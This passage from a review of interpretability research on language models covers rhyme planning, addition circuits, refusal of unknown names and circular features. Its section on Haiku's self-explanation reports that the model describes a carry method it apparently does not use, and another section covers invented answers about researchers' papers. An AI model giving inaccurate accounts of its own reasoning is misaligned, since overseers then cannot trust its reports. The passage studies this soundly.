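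Steering at the last word of the first line shifted every model towards the new rhyme. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without steering. For example, Gemma-2-9B had followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

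Maar and colleagues also tested whether models write the second line of a couplet to prepare for its rhyme. They took second lines that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted the final word and the couplet's first line, and had the model supply the missing word. Without the first line to rhyme with, all 23 models still supplied a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme almost as well as normal lines led towards the original one. By this measure, even the smallest models plan backward a little.

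Controlling the specific word was harder. When they tried to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, steering at the line break changed the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. So these open models often represent a rhyming sound in advance, whereas Haiku represented specific words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers suspect that planning for specific words emerges in larger models.

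Ma and Rui show how misleading a probe can be on this question. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the rhyme result doesn't reflect a general ability to predict that far ahead.

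Ma and Rui then checked whether the models use this information. One of their prompts was a first line ending in "a sudden sense of fright". They replaced its activations at the line break with those from the same line ending in "fear", and counted how often the continuation rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, 63% of continuations did when the replacement was made at the most effective layer (95% confidence interval 48–78%). In the 13 other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was close to zero. These models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't rely on it. Most of them changed their rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the word "fright" instead.

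In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break at about layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. Passing the altered rhyme through only these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the full effect. Changing three or fewer heads did almost nothing. The patching study used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across them, so the exact figures are uncertain. The contrast with the other models is much larger than that uncertainty, and steering gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

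### Transcoders on smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the dictionary approach on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study.) They started with a simpler task: after "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has to output "an" before "accountant". Features for "accountant" are already active at that point, and suppressing such features made the model less likely to output "an" correctly. This meets their strict definition of planning, though the model is planning only one word ahead.

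In couplets, the larger models used a different mechanism. They started the second line with little sign of a plan. Later, features that detect an approaching line ending made the models attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyming features at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of around 60% for the largest model. The words in the middle of the line also changed, by more than random variation would explain. But when the researchers steered the model towards the new rhyme, it was no more likely to produce one after the altered line than after the original. They concluded that the models plan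 forward but show no strong evidence of planning backward.

They did find hints of something closer to Haiku's behaviour. In a few couplets, the largest model activated a feature for a specific word, such as "night", shortly before it wrote "in the night". Steering ordinary stories with such features sometimes produced a fitting phrase, but only 10% of attempts produced coherent text that contained the word and adapted the words before it to fit.

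Jacopin at first reported a successful replication in two even smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Jacopin suppressed the features for one rhyme and injected a feature for a word with a different rhyme, such as "around", at each token of an unfinished poem. As in Haiku, the change worked at only one position. But this was the last token of the prompt, directly before the missing rhyme, where the injected feature can make the model more likely to output that word next even if the model hasn't planned anything. In July 2026 Jacopin added a correction stating that the line break had no causal role in these models. Jacopin also narrowed an earlier claim that researchers need transcoders to see planning, and now claims only that the six other methods tried did not reveal it.

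A follow-up by Jacopin (2026), *Planning or Improvisation?*, tests the line break much more thoroughly, in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin injected a word at a line break and had the models write the full line that followed. If the word acted as a plan, it should have appeared at the end of that line. In Gemma-2-2B, it appeared at the beginning in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the town, she went about." The feature strongly affected the next word but had almost no effect on the rhyme.

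This failure could have come from using the wrong features. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a finished line, but Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders and looked instead for features that directly promote rhyming words. This search would have missed a more abstract plan, so Jacopin also ran a patching experiment that doesn't depend on a transcoder, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where they set up different rhymes. Jacopin replaced the activations at the following line break with those from the other poem, at every layer, and had Gemma-2-2B write the fourth line. The line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

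This is strong evidence that Gemma-2-2B does not store a usable rhyme at the line break, but much weaker evidence about planning in general. The experiment covers one small model, which rhymed only about 30% of the time on these prompts. Llama-3.2-1B rhymed too rarely to include. The patch also left the third line's last word unchanged, so the model could still attend to that word and derive the original rhyme from it. Jacopin describes the result as a failure to recover the line-break plan at this scale, not as a refutation of the work on Haiku.

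### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by where the researchers intervened:

| Study | Models | Changing the end of the first line | Changing the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No effect from injecting "green" | Injected word ended the line in 70% of cases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Changed the rhyme in all models | Pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B |
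| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Changed the rhyme in most models | Changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | Changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models | – |
| Jacopin | Gemma-2-2B (patching) | – | No detectable effect |

Size explains only part of the pattern. None of the groups found a clear effect at the line break in a model with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and Jacopin estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models in the follow-up. But Gemma-2-9B relies on the line break, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Something about the Gemma models' design or training must also matter, and nobody has identified it. Tokenization can't fully explain the difference. Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models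 also separate them and show no effect.

Even where the line break matters, the model may also store the rhyme elsewhere. In Gemma-3-27B, Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the line break, to the last word of the first line, or to both. The model still planned well when only one was blocked, and failed only when both were. Haiku could have a similar backup. The test with "green" doesn't rule this out, because it injected a word at each position and didn't change the sound of the first line's last word.

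The harder disagreement is whether relying on that last word counts as planning. To rhyme with "fright", any model has to get the sound from "fright". Replacing the activations at "fright" with those of "fear" is much like giving the model a different first line, and a model that improvised would change its rhyme just as readily. The result shows where the model gets the sound but not when it chooses a word, so evidence for planning has to come from the rest of the line.

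Maar and colleagues found backward planning in every model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in Qwen3. Their tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the wording of the second could point to the rhyme, and they counted any improvement over chance as evidence. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering towards the new rhyme, so the wording may have had less to contribute. The two results are compatible if small models slightly favour words that suit a sound without choosing a particular ending. That would be a much weaker kind of planning than writing "like a starving" to reach "rabbit".

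### How unexpected the finding was

The couplet partly confirms what was already known, since language models could rhyme and earlier studies had found information about later text in their activations. But those studies had not shown a model picking candidate words for the end of a line before starting it, then building the line around one of them. Lindsey and colleagues had expected no such planning, and got the idea from the graph. Their interventions support it in Haiku, and the results from Gemma-3-27B make it more plausible that a large model would use the line break to plan.

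This makes the mechanism a substantial surprising detail, but not a genuine surprise, because the literature already described models preparing for text they have yet to write. Planning was also the obvious alternative to improvisation as an explanation of how a model rhymes. A reader who gives more weight to the researchers' own expectation could reasonably rank the finding higher. It is unsettled whether models other than Haiku represent several complete candidate words at the line break, since the open models mostly showed control over sounds.

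Researchers using simpler methods confirmed parts of the finding, but they did not propose it. Maar and colleagues write on their project's page at Manifund, a funding platform, that they set out to provide quantitative evidence for the planning Anthropic had reported. They also mention earlier research in which steering vectors made a model use a chosen rhyme family. That research is the closest thing on record to an independent route to the finding, but controlling a rhyme doesn't suggest that the model chooses its final word in advance. Hanna and Ameisen, Ma and Rui, and Jacopin also started from the published result.

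Testing the hypothesis was cheap once it existed. Maar and colleagues recall spending about $600–800 on computing for all their experiments, whereas training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest model takes days on an expensive processor. Researchers might also have got the idea from a simpler dictionary. In a public SAE for Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found a latent for words that rhyme with "night". It tends to fire at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where the model needs a rhyme, but not after the second. It is harder to say whether someone would have found the mechanism without any dictionary. According to Hanna and Ameisen, nobody had studied the internal mechanism of rhyming before the work on Haiku, so there are no earlier failures by other methods to compare it with.

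## Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Unlike rhyming, addition had been studied without dictionaries by several groups before the work on Haiku, which makes it easier to tell which parts of Haiku's method were new. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum, working out the last digit separately, and combining the two. It also describes two other methods Haiku could have used: memorising a huge table of sums, or following the longhand method that children learn at school.

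### From 36 + 59 to 95

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the circuit that produced the answer. In one path, which estimates the sum, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In another path, which finds the last digit, features for a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. Consecutive numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so this works if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum.

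To see what each feature responds to, the researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a square grid, with one number along each side. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers produces stripes parallel to a side. A feature for sums near 92 produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature that responded exactly when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9 would produce two sets of 100 evenly spaced dots, one for sums like 36 + 59 and one for sums like 59 + 36.

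These plots cover every sum of this size, so researchers don't have to guess what a feature means from a few texts. Such guesses can easily be wrong. From texts alone, Anthropic's researchers had thought the feature for 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5.

They call it a lookup table feature, because it holds one entry of the addition table for single digits. A short argument shows why Haiku might need such features. A transcoder feature adds up contributions from its inputs and fires if the total is above zero. If it receives the last digits a and b separately, its total is

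f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

where u and v are the contributions of the two digits and c is a constant. It follows that

f(6, 9) + f(5, 0) = f(6, 0) + f(5, 9)

because both sides contain the same terms. A feature for sums ending in 5 has to fire for 6 + 9 and 5 + 0, so the left side is positive. But then at least one total on the right is positive too, and the feature also fires for 6 + 0 or 5 + 9, which end in 6 and 4. No feature can therefore get from separate digits to the last digit of their sum in one step. Lookup features solve the problem, because each can respond to a single pair of digits, and a later feature can collect all the pairs that give 5.

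Anthropic's researchers also tested the circuit in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the whole last-digit path weakened, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as it would if the circuit looked up 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the exact digits of these answers are not a reliable guide. Suppressing the lookup features spread the likely answers over a range of about 5, roughly as expected if Haiku had only the estimate left.

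### The same feature in citations and astronomical tables

Lindsey and colleagues found that many of the ordinary texts that activated the feature for 6 and 9 contained no written sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where Haiku had to predict the year. *Polymer* published volume 1 in 1960 and, at one volume a year, reached volume 36 in 1995, so the year can be calculated as 1959 + 36.

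In another text, a table of astronomical measurements, the feature was most active where Haiku had to predict the minute a measurement ended. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one had started at minute 6, so Haiku predicted 45. The feature was also active in a table of costs that rose by $8,970 a row, where the entry after $26,880 began with 35.

The attribution graph for the *Polymer* citation contained five features that the researchers had already seen in simple sums. These features worked with others for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku calculates the year instead of only remembering it.

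The published test covers only the citation. For the other texts, the evidence is that the feature was active and that an addition would explain its activity. Lindsey and colleagues also don't know how Haiku detects that a text requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

Haiku can also use a sum without stating it. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly answers 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push Haiku towards saying "9", but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the multiplication. The researchers say this graph suggests a general strategy.

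### Haiku's account of its own method

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They then traced how it had produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same set of features as before. Their explanation is that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process, so its description needn't match its method.

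Part of Haiku's explanation is close to the truth, since looking up 6 + 9 is much like adding the ones. The carry is doubtful, but the most striking interventions don't rule it out, because the school method also gives 98 if 36 becomes 39, and 1998 if the volume number becomes 39. Swapping in digits that need no carry, such as 1 and 2, would be more informative. The school method would then give 83, while combining an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3 would give 93. A carry would have to pass from the ones to the tens, so the better evidence against one, for now, is that the estimate stayed mostly intact when the last-digit path weakened.

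### What researchers knew before March 2025

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied small networks trained only on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They found that the networks represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation, a method now called the Clock algorithm.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou and colleagues, June 2024) reported related representations in ordinary language models. A Fourier feature with period T places a number n at an angle of 360° × n/T. With a period of 10, each unit adds 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the angle of every number ending in 5. A period of 2 distinguishes only odd from even numbers, while long periods indicate a number's approximate size.

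Zhou and colleagues found that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer using features with long periods, while attention layers mainly do modular addition using features with short periods. They published this division between a rough estimate and an exact remainder nine months before the Haiku study. But they did not explain how the model manipulates these features to reach the correct answer, as Lindsey and colleagues point out.

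In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) assigned individual neurons to simple rules, which they call heuristics. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05", and they assigned it to one rule for results that match "005" and another for results from 4 to 6. They argued that a model does arithmetic by combining the effects of many such rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a single algorithm.

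Anthropic's researchers took the idea for their plots from this work on neurons. They also acknowledge that Nikankin and colleagues had already found counterparts of many of Haiku's features, both rough and precise. The neuron study did not describe how the rules feed into one another, with lookup features between the inputs and the sum.

Kantamneni and Tegmark described more of the algorithm in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, published in February 2025, too late to have shaped the work on Haiku. They found that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix. One part grows linearly with the number, and the other four trace circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The helix takes nine values to describe, one for the linear part and two for each circle.

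Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models use the Clock algorithm to turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. At some layers, the nine-value helix for the sum fitted the activations at the last token better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. In the model they describe in most detail, they concluded that the MLPs in layers 14–18 built this helix. The MLPs in layers 19–27 and a few attention heads then used it to produce the answer.

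They had thus gone beyond showing that models represent numbers periodically. They had also found that the helix matters for subtraction, multiplication and integer division, though these were all explicit arithmetic tasks. The helix doesn't account for Haiku's features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which Anthropic's researchers found can't be described by a few waves.

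### Reconciling the accounts

The accounts of addition are more compatible than they sound, because a lookup feature and a set of Fourier features can carry the same information. Anything that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it is a sum of waves with periods such as 10, 5 and 2.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connected Fourier features to particular neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without using a dictionary. They searched for a small set of directions along which copying activity from one prompt to another would change the model's answer predictably. This showed that the MLP in layer 18 combines the two numbers. They then picked out the 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, whose output aligned most closely with the directions for the answer.

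Turning these 28 neurons off reduced the model's addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while turning off all the other neurons in the same MLP reduced it only to 86%. They form separate groups, which fire with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to the Fourier features with its own period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs combine into a vector that points to the angle of the sum. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues turned off just these two, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer of the wrong parity.

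These results support a combination of the Fourier and neuron accounts, but they differ from earlier findings in two ways. Zhou and colleagues attributed modular addition mainly to attention layers, whereas these neurons are in an MLP. Both may be right, since the two groups studied different models. The neurons in Llama also work in periodic groups rather than as a table with an entry for each pair of digits.

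That difference may come from the models' design. Anthropic's researchers attribute the lookup features to a limit on units that respond to a sum of their inputs, as both Haiku's neurons and the transcoder's features do. Llama's neurons multiply two such sums, so the argument about 6 + 9 and 5 + 0 doesn't apply to them. A transcoder trained on Llama would still have the limit, so it might show lookup features that Llama itself doesn't need.

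Other work suggests that some models do allow for carries. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to account for a carry before it reaches the digits that cause it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, concluded from probes and digit-by-digit accuracy that models look only one digit ahead. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, this rule includes the tens, which add up to 9, but misses the carry from 7 + 5 that makes them 10. The rule works fairly well for two numbers but fails when there are more numbers to add, because the carries are more complicated. So even if Haiku doesn't carry a 1 in 36 + 59, that may not be true of all models or all sums.

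### How unexpected each part was

The parallel paths confirm earlier findings. Zhou and colleagues had already described an estimate of the sum alongside modular addition, and Nikankin and colleagues had found rough and precise rules in neurons. Inspecting neurons had therefore largely suggested the idea already. Asking Haiku how it adds would have been misleading, because it describes the method taught in school.

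The lookup features are a surprising but minor detail. Someone who knew the Clock algorithm would have expected rotation, not a separate feature for each pair of digits. But a 2024 forum post, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, had already suggested that networks combine simple functions, including lookups, across layers. The argument from the architecture can also be made with only pen and paper. Plots of neurons might have revealed the same lookup entries in Haiku, but the neurons in Llama would have suggested periodic groups instead.

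The reuse of addition features in citations and tables is the strongest candidate for an unexpected finding. Nobody on record had proposed that the features a model uses for 36 + 59 would also help it date a journal article. The researchers got the idea from the dictionary, when they noticed these texts while inspecting a feature they had found in a sum. It counts as a surprising detail rather than a genuine surprise because Kantamneni and Tegmark had already shown that models use a shared representation of numbers for several kinds of arithmetic.

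Later work makes such reuse more credible. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses the same neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. They had thought it natural to expect a separate calculation for each cycle. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, reports that the shared mechanism was a surprise, although the Haiku study had come out more than a year earlier.

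Researchers could have found the citations by inspecting neurons if they had recorded the neurons' activity on ordinary text as well as sums. Prompting would probably not have suggested that the model calculates the year, because a model that gives the right year for a volume of *Polymer* might have memorized it. Someone who already suspected a calculation could test for it with an invented journal.

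The mismatch between Haiku's explanation and its method confirms a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models can give unfaithful explanations. Half of the evidence for the mismatch is also available through prompting, because anyone can ask a model how it added two numbers. By late 2024, researchers could have compared the reply with the published work on neurons and seen that the two disagreed.

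## Recognising unknown names and declining to answer

When a user asks a model about a person it knows nothing about, it has to either decline or make something up, which researchers call hallucinating. Researchers using sparse dictionaries have reported an internal signal for whether a name is familiar, though probes had already detected it. They have also reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and answers only when something familiar suppresses that response. This second finding is newer, but not every model seems to have such a default.

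### Latents for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) first tested what Google's Gemma 2 models knew about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They had the models complete prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded everything in between.

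They then ran the names through public SAEs for every layer and recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name. Each latent got a score for detecting unknown names:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

The score for known names is the same difference reversed. To find latents that work for every kind of entity, they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four kinds. For example, a latent that is active on 90% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.8 for players. If it is also active on 50% of unknown songs and 30% of known ones, it scores only 0.2 for songs, so it ranks below a latent that scores 0.5 for all four kinds. The top-ranked latent for unknown names responds to the made-up player Wilson Brown and to the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

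The researchers next steered the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, on 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the direction for unknown names, the model declined almost every time. Adding the direction for known names made it decline slightly less often. The added vectors were about twice the size of the activations, so these results show what the direction can do more than what it normally does. To better test its normal use, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined far less often. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

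The unknown-name latent also affects recall. Some attention heads copy facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Steering with the latent reduced their attention even to names the model knew.

Ferrando and colleagues chose the latents using labels for known and unknown entities, so the idea of a familiarity signal came from them, not from the dictionary. Anyone with the same labels could have trained a probe, and *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) describes such probes for a similar set of entities.

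The dictionary provided information that the labels could not. The SAEs were trained on the base model, before chat training, yet their latents changed how often the chat model declined to answer. This suggests that chat training reused an existing signal, as earlier papers on fine-tuning had proposed. In a separate search, the researchers used right and wrong answers as labels and found a latent whose activation was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the same latent also activated on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation".

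### Earlier evidence that models track what they know

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict the probability that they could answer a question correctly. Models trained on trivia could partly predict which maths and coding problems they would get right, though their probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. The predicted probabilities also rose when the prompt included a relevant document.

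A model could predict its own performance by learning which questions are hard in general. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each predicted its own performance slightly better than the other's.

The closest precedent is a probe described in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024). It predicted what share of questions about an entity a model would answer correctly, using the model's activations on the entity's name alone. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 with actual accuracy, depending on the model, compared with about 0.3 for the number of visits to the entity's Wikipedia page. The probe's scores were also lower for entities on which the model hedged more often. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities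 raised the scores for those entities.

By June 2024, researchers had published a signal that they could read from a name alone and that tracked hedging. Ferrando and colleagues cite this work, and their main advance was to show that changing such a signal changes whether the model answers.

### Batkin, Jordan and Karpathy

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model. Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. But when they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the dialogue format, it continued with "Pickleball".

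In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sport pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that are active in almost any user-assistant dialogue fed directly into this group, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that it is on by default. "Unknown name" features strengthened it further, and they also seemed to be on by default whenever a name appeared.

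When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. In the graph, features for Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

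These two prompts alone can't separate a default from a simpler arrangement in which unfamiliar names switch refusal on:

default: refusal signal = constant from the dialogue − suppression by familiar names

detector: refusal signal = activation by unfamiliar names

Both give a strong signal for Batkin and a weak one for Jordan. Removing the familiarity features from the Jordan prompt would distinguish them, because only the default would then restore refusal. Lindsey and colleagues tried something close to this by inhibiting the known-answer features. Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which supports the default but is far from a reliable refusal.

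Other results fitted less well. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku decline, although a similar intervention made Gemma 2 2B decline a question about LeBron James. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The circuit offers an explanation for some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher at Anthropic, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers inhibited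 them enough, Haiku declined to answer. When they activated known-answer features for Batson, it made up a paper. Haiku's wrong answer about Karpathy therefore seems to have come from features that responded to a familiar name as if the answer were known. This case study covers one natural hallucination, so it doesn't show how many others have the same cause.

### A simpler route to the default

Anthropic called the default refusal "counter-intuitive" in its summary of the research, and no earlier paper seems to have described this circuit. But a fine-tuning experiment had already suggested that refusal could be a fallback. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a model learns a single "blind guess" for training questions it can't answer, and gives that guess whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

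Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" responses, but spread across questions regardless of familiarity, and how often it declined to answer didn't depend on how familiar the test question was.

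Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a guess with probability p of being right earned 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average. If declining also lost 3 points, guessing was never worse than declining. If declining scored 0, guessing was better only when p was above 0.6. A random choice among four options has p = 0.25 and scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the model trained to lose 3 points for declining guessed more, while the model trained with no penalty for declining declined more.

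This experiment could have led someone to propose that a chat model falls back on refusal when it recognises nothing. Prompting is an even easier way to get this hint, since Haiku invented a sport for Batkin in plain text but declined to answer in a dialogue. Neither result shows that familiar names suppress an active refusal signal, because a detector for unfamiliar names could produce the same behaviour.

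Asking a model what it knows would have been less useful. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various entities, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones.

### Tests in other models

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides the best evidence against a universal default. Kazei gave three small models 784 factual questions, many about events after their training data ended. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent questions that it didn't answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B declined about a third.

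In a public SAE for Qwen, Kazei found latents that marked refusals but none that marked wrong answers in general. One latent promoted the word "As", which opens the model's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff". Adding this latent's direction to the model's activations made all 30 tested wrong answers start with a typical refusal opening, but only about a third became real refusals. Forcing the model to write the opening words, without changing its activations, worked about as well.

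Kazei concluded that Qwen's default is to attempt an answer, the reverse of Haiku's. Training may explain the difference. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no such step in the report on Qwen3. That fits what Kang and colleagues found. However, the conclusion about Qwen depends partly on Kazei's failure to find a latent, and the SAE captured only about half of the variance in the activations. Qwen also refused only questions about recent events, so its refusals may reveal little about how it handles unfamiliar names.

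Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, reached a similar conclusion without a dictionary. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and measured the gap in score between the top token for starting an answer and the top token for starting a refusal. By learning which attention heads and MLPs they could switch off, they narrowed the decision down to a median of 5.2% of these components. Support for answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, and the push towards declining came later. That push was often too weak, so on average the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

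Nguyen and colleagues found that removing components that favour answering switched the model from declining to answering in 31.7% of cases, and from answering to declining in only 3.4%. If these components worked by holding back a default refusal, removing them should have made the model decline more. But removal also made the models worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and most of the questions either lacked the evidence needed to answer them or had no definite answer. Haiku could therefore still use a default refusal for names.

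The familiarity signal has held up better, although researchers don't always measure the same thing. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used labelled answers to select fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models, then used those neurons to detect hallucinations. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", detection was 72–97% accurate in five of the models but only 43% accurate in Llama-3.1-8B, worse than with randomly chosen neurons. The selected neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, which fits the idea that chat training builds on an existing signal.

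These neurons don't seem to be dedicated to hallucination, because amplifying them also made models more likely to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions. A re-test, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons can be used to detect hallucinations and that they affect accuracy, but found that they are samples from larger groups of correlated neurons. None of the neurons were common to all three sets of questions.

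Whether a model answers may also depend on the kind of fact requested, as well as on how familiar the name is. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes this in a study of questions about invented entities and 15 kinds of fact. For some kinds, a simple linear function takes a model from the subject to a plausible answer, so the model can easily produce one even when it knows nothing about the subject.

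### How unexpected each part was

Ferrando and colleagues used labels to look for the familiarity signal, which Gottesman and Geva had already found with a probe, so finding it again confirmed a known result. Ferrando and colleagues also made a useful addition by showing that one latent covers players, films, cities and songs, and affects refusals.

The default-and-suppression circuit is a surprising detail about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues set out to find what stops the model from hallucinating, but they inferred the circuit's arrangement from the graphs. Kang and colleagues had anticipated the fallback behaviour but had not described the circuit behind it. The evidence for this circuit is weaker than the evidence for planned rhymes, because the interventions had to be so strong and one of the most natural ones failed. Whether language models in general have such a circuit is unsettled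 at best, and the evidence from Qwen points against it.

Researchers would not need a sparse dictionary to test whether refusal is the default in an open chat model. They could compute the difference between the model's mean activations on familiar and unfamiliar names, then remove that direction from its activations while it answers questions about familiar people. If refusal is the default, the model should start to decline.

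## Circles and other curved features

Most of the features described so far are single directions, along which a model's activity can be weaker or stronger. A single direction suits a property like the familiarity of a name, but not the days of the week, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to show that language models arrange the days in a circle, which takes two directions to describe. Later research has supported this finding, but researchers also found that the circle appears in simple word counts, and that at least one model doesn't do calendar sums by moving around it.

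### From clusters of latents to a circle

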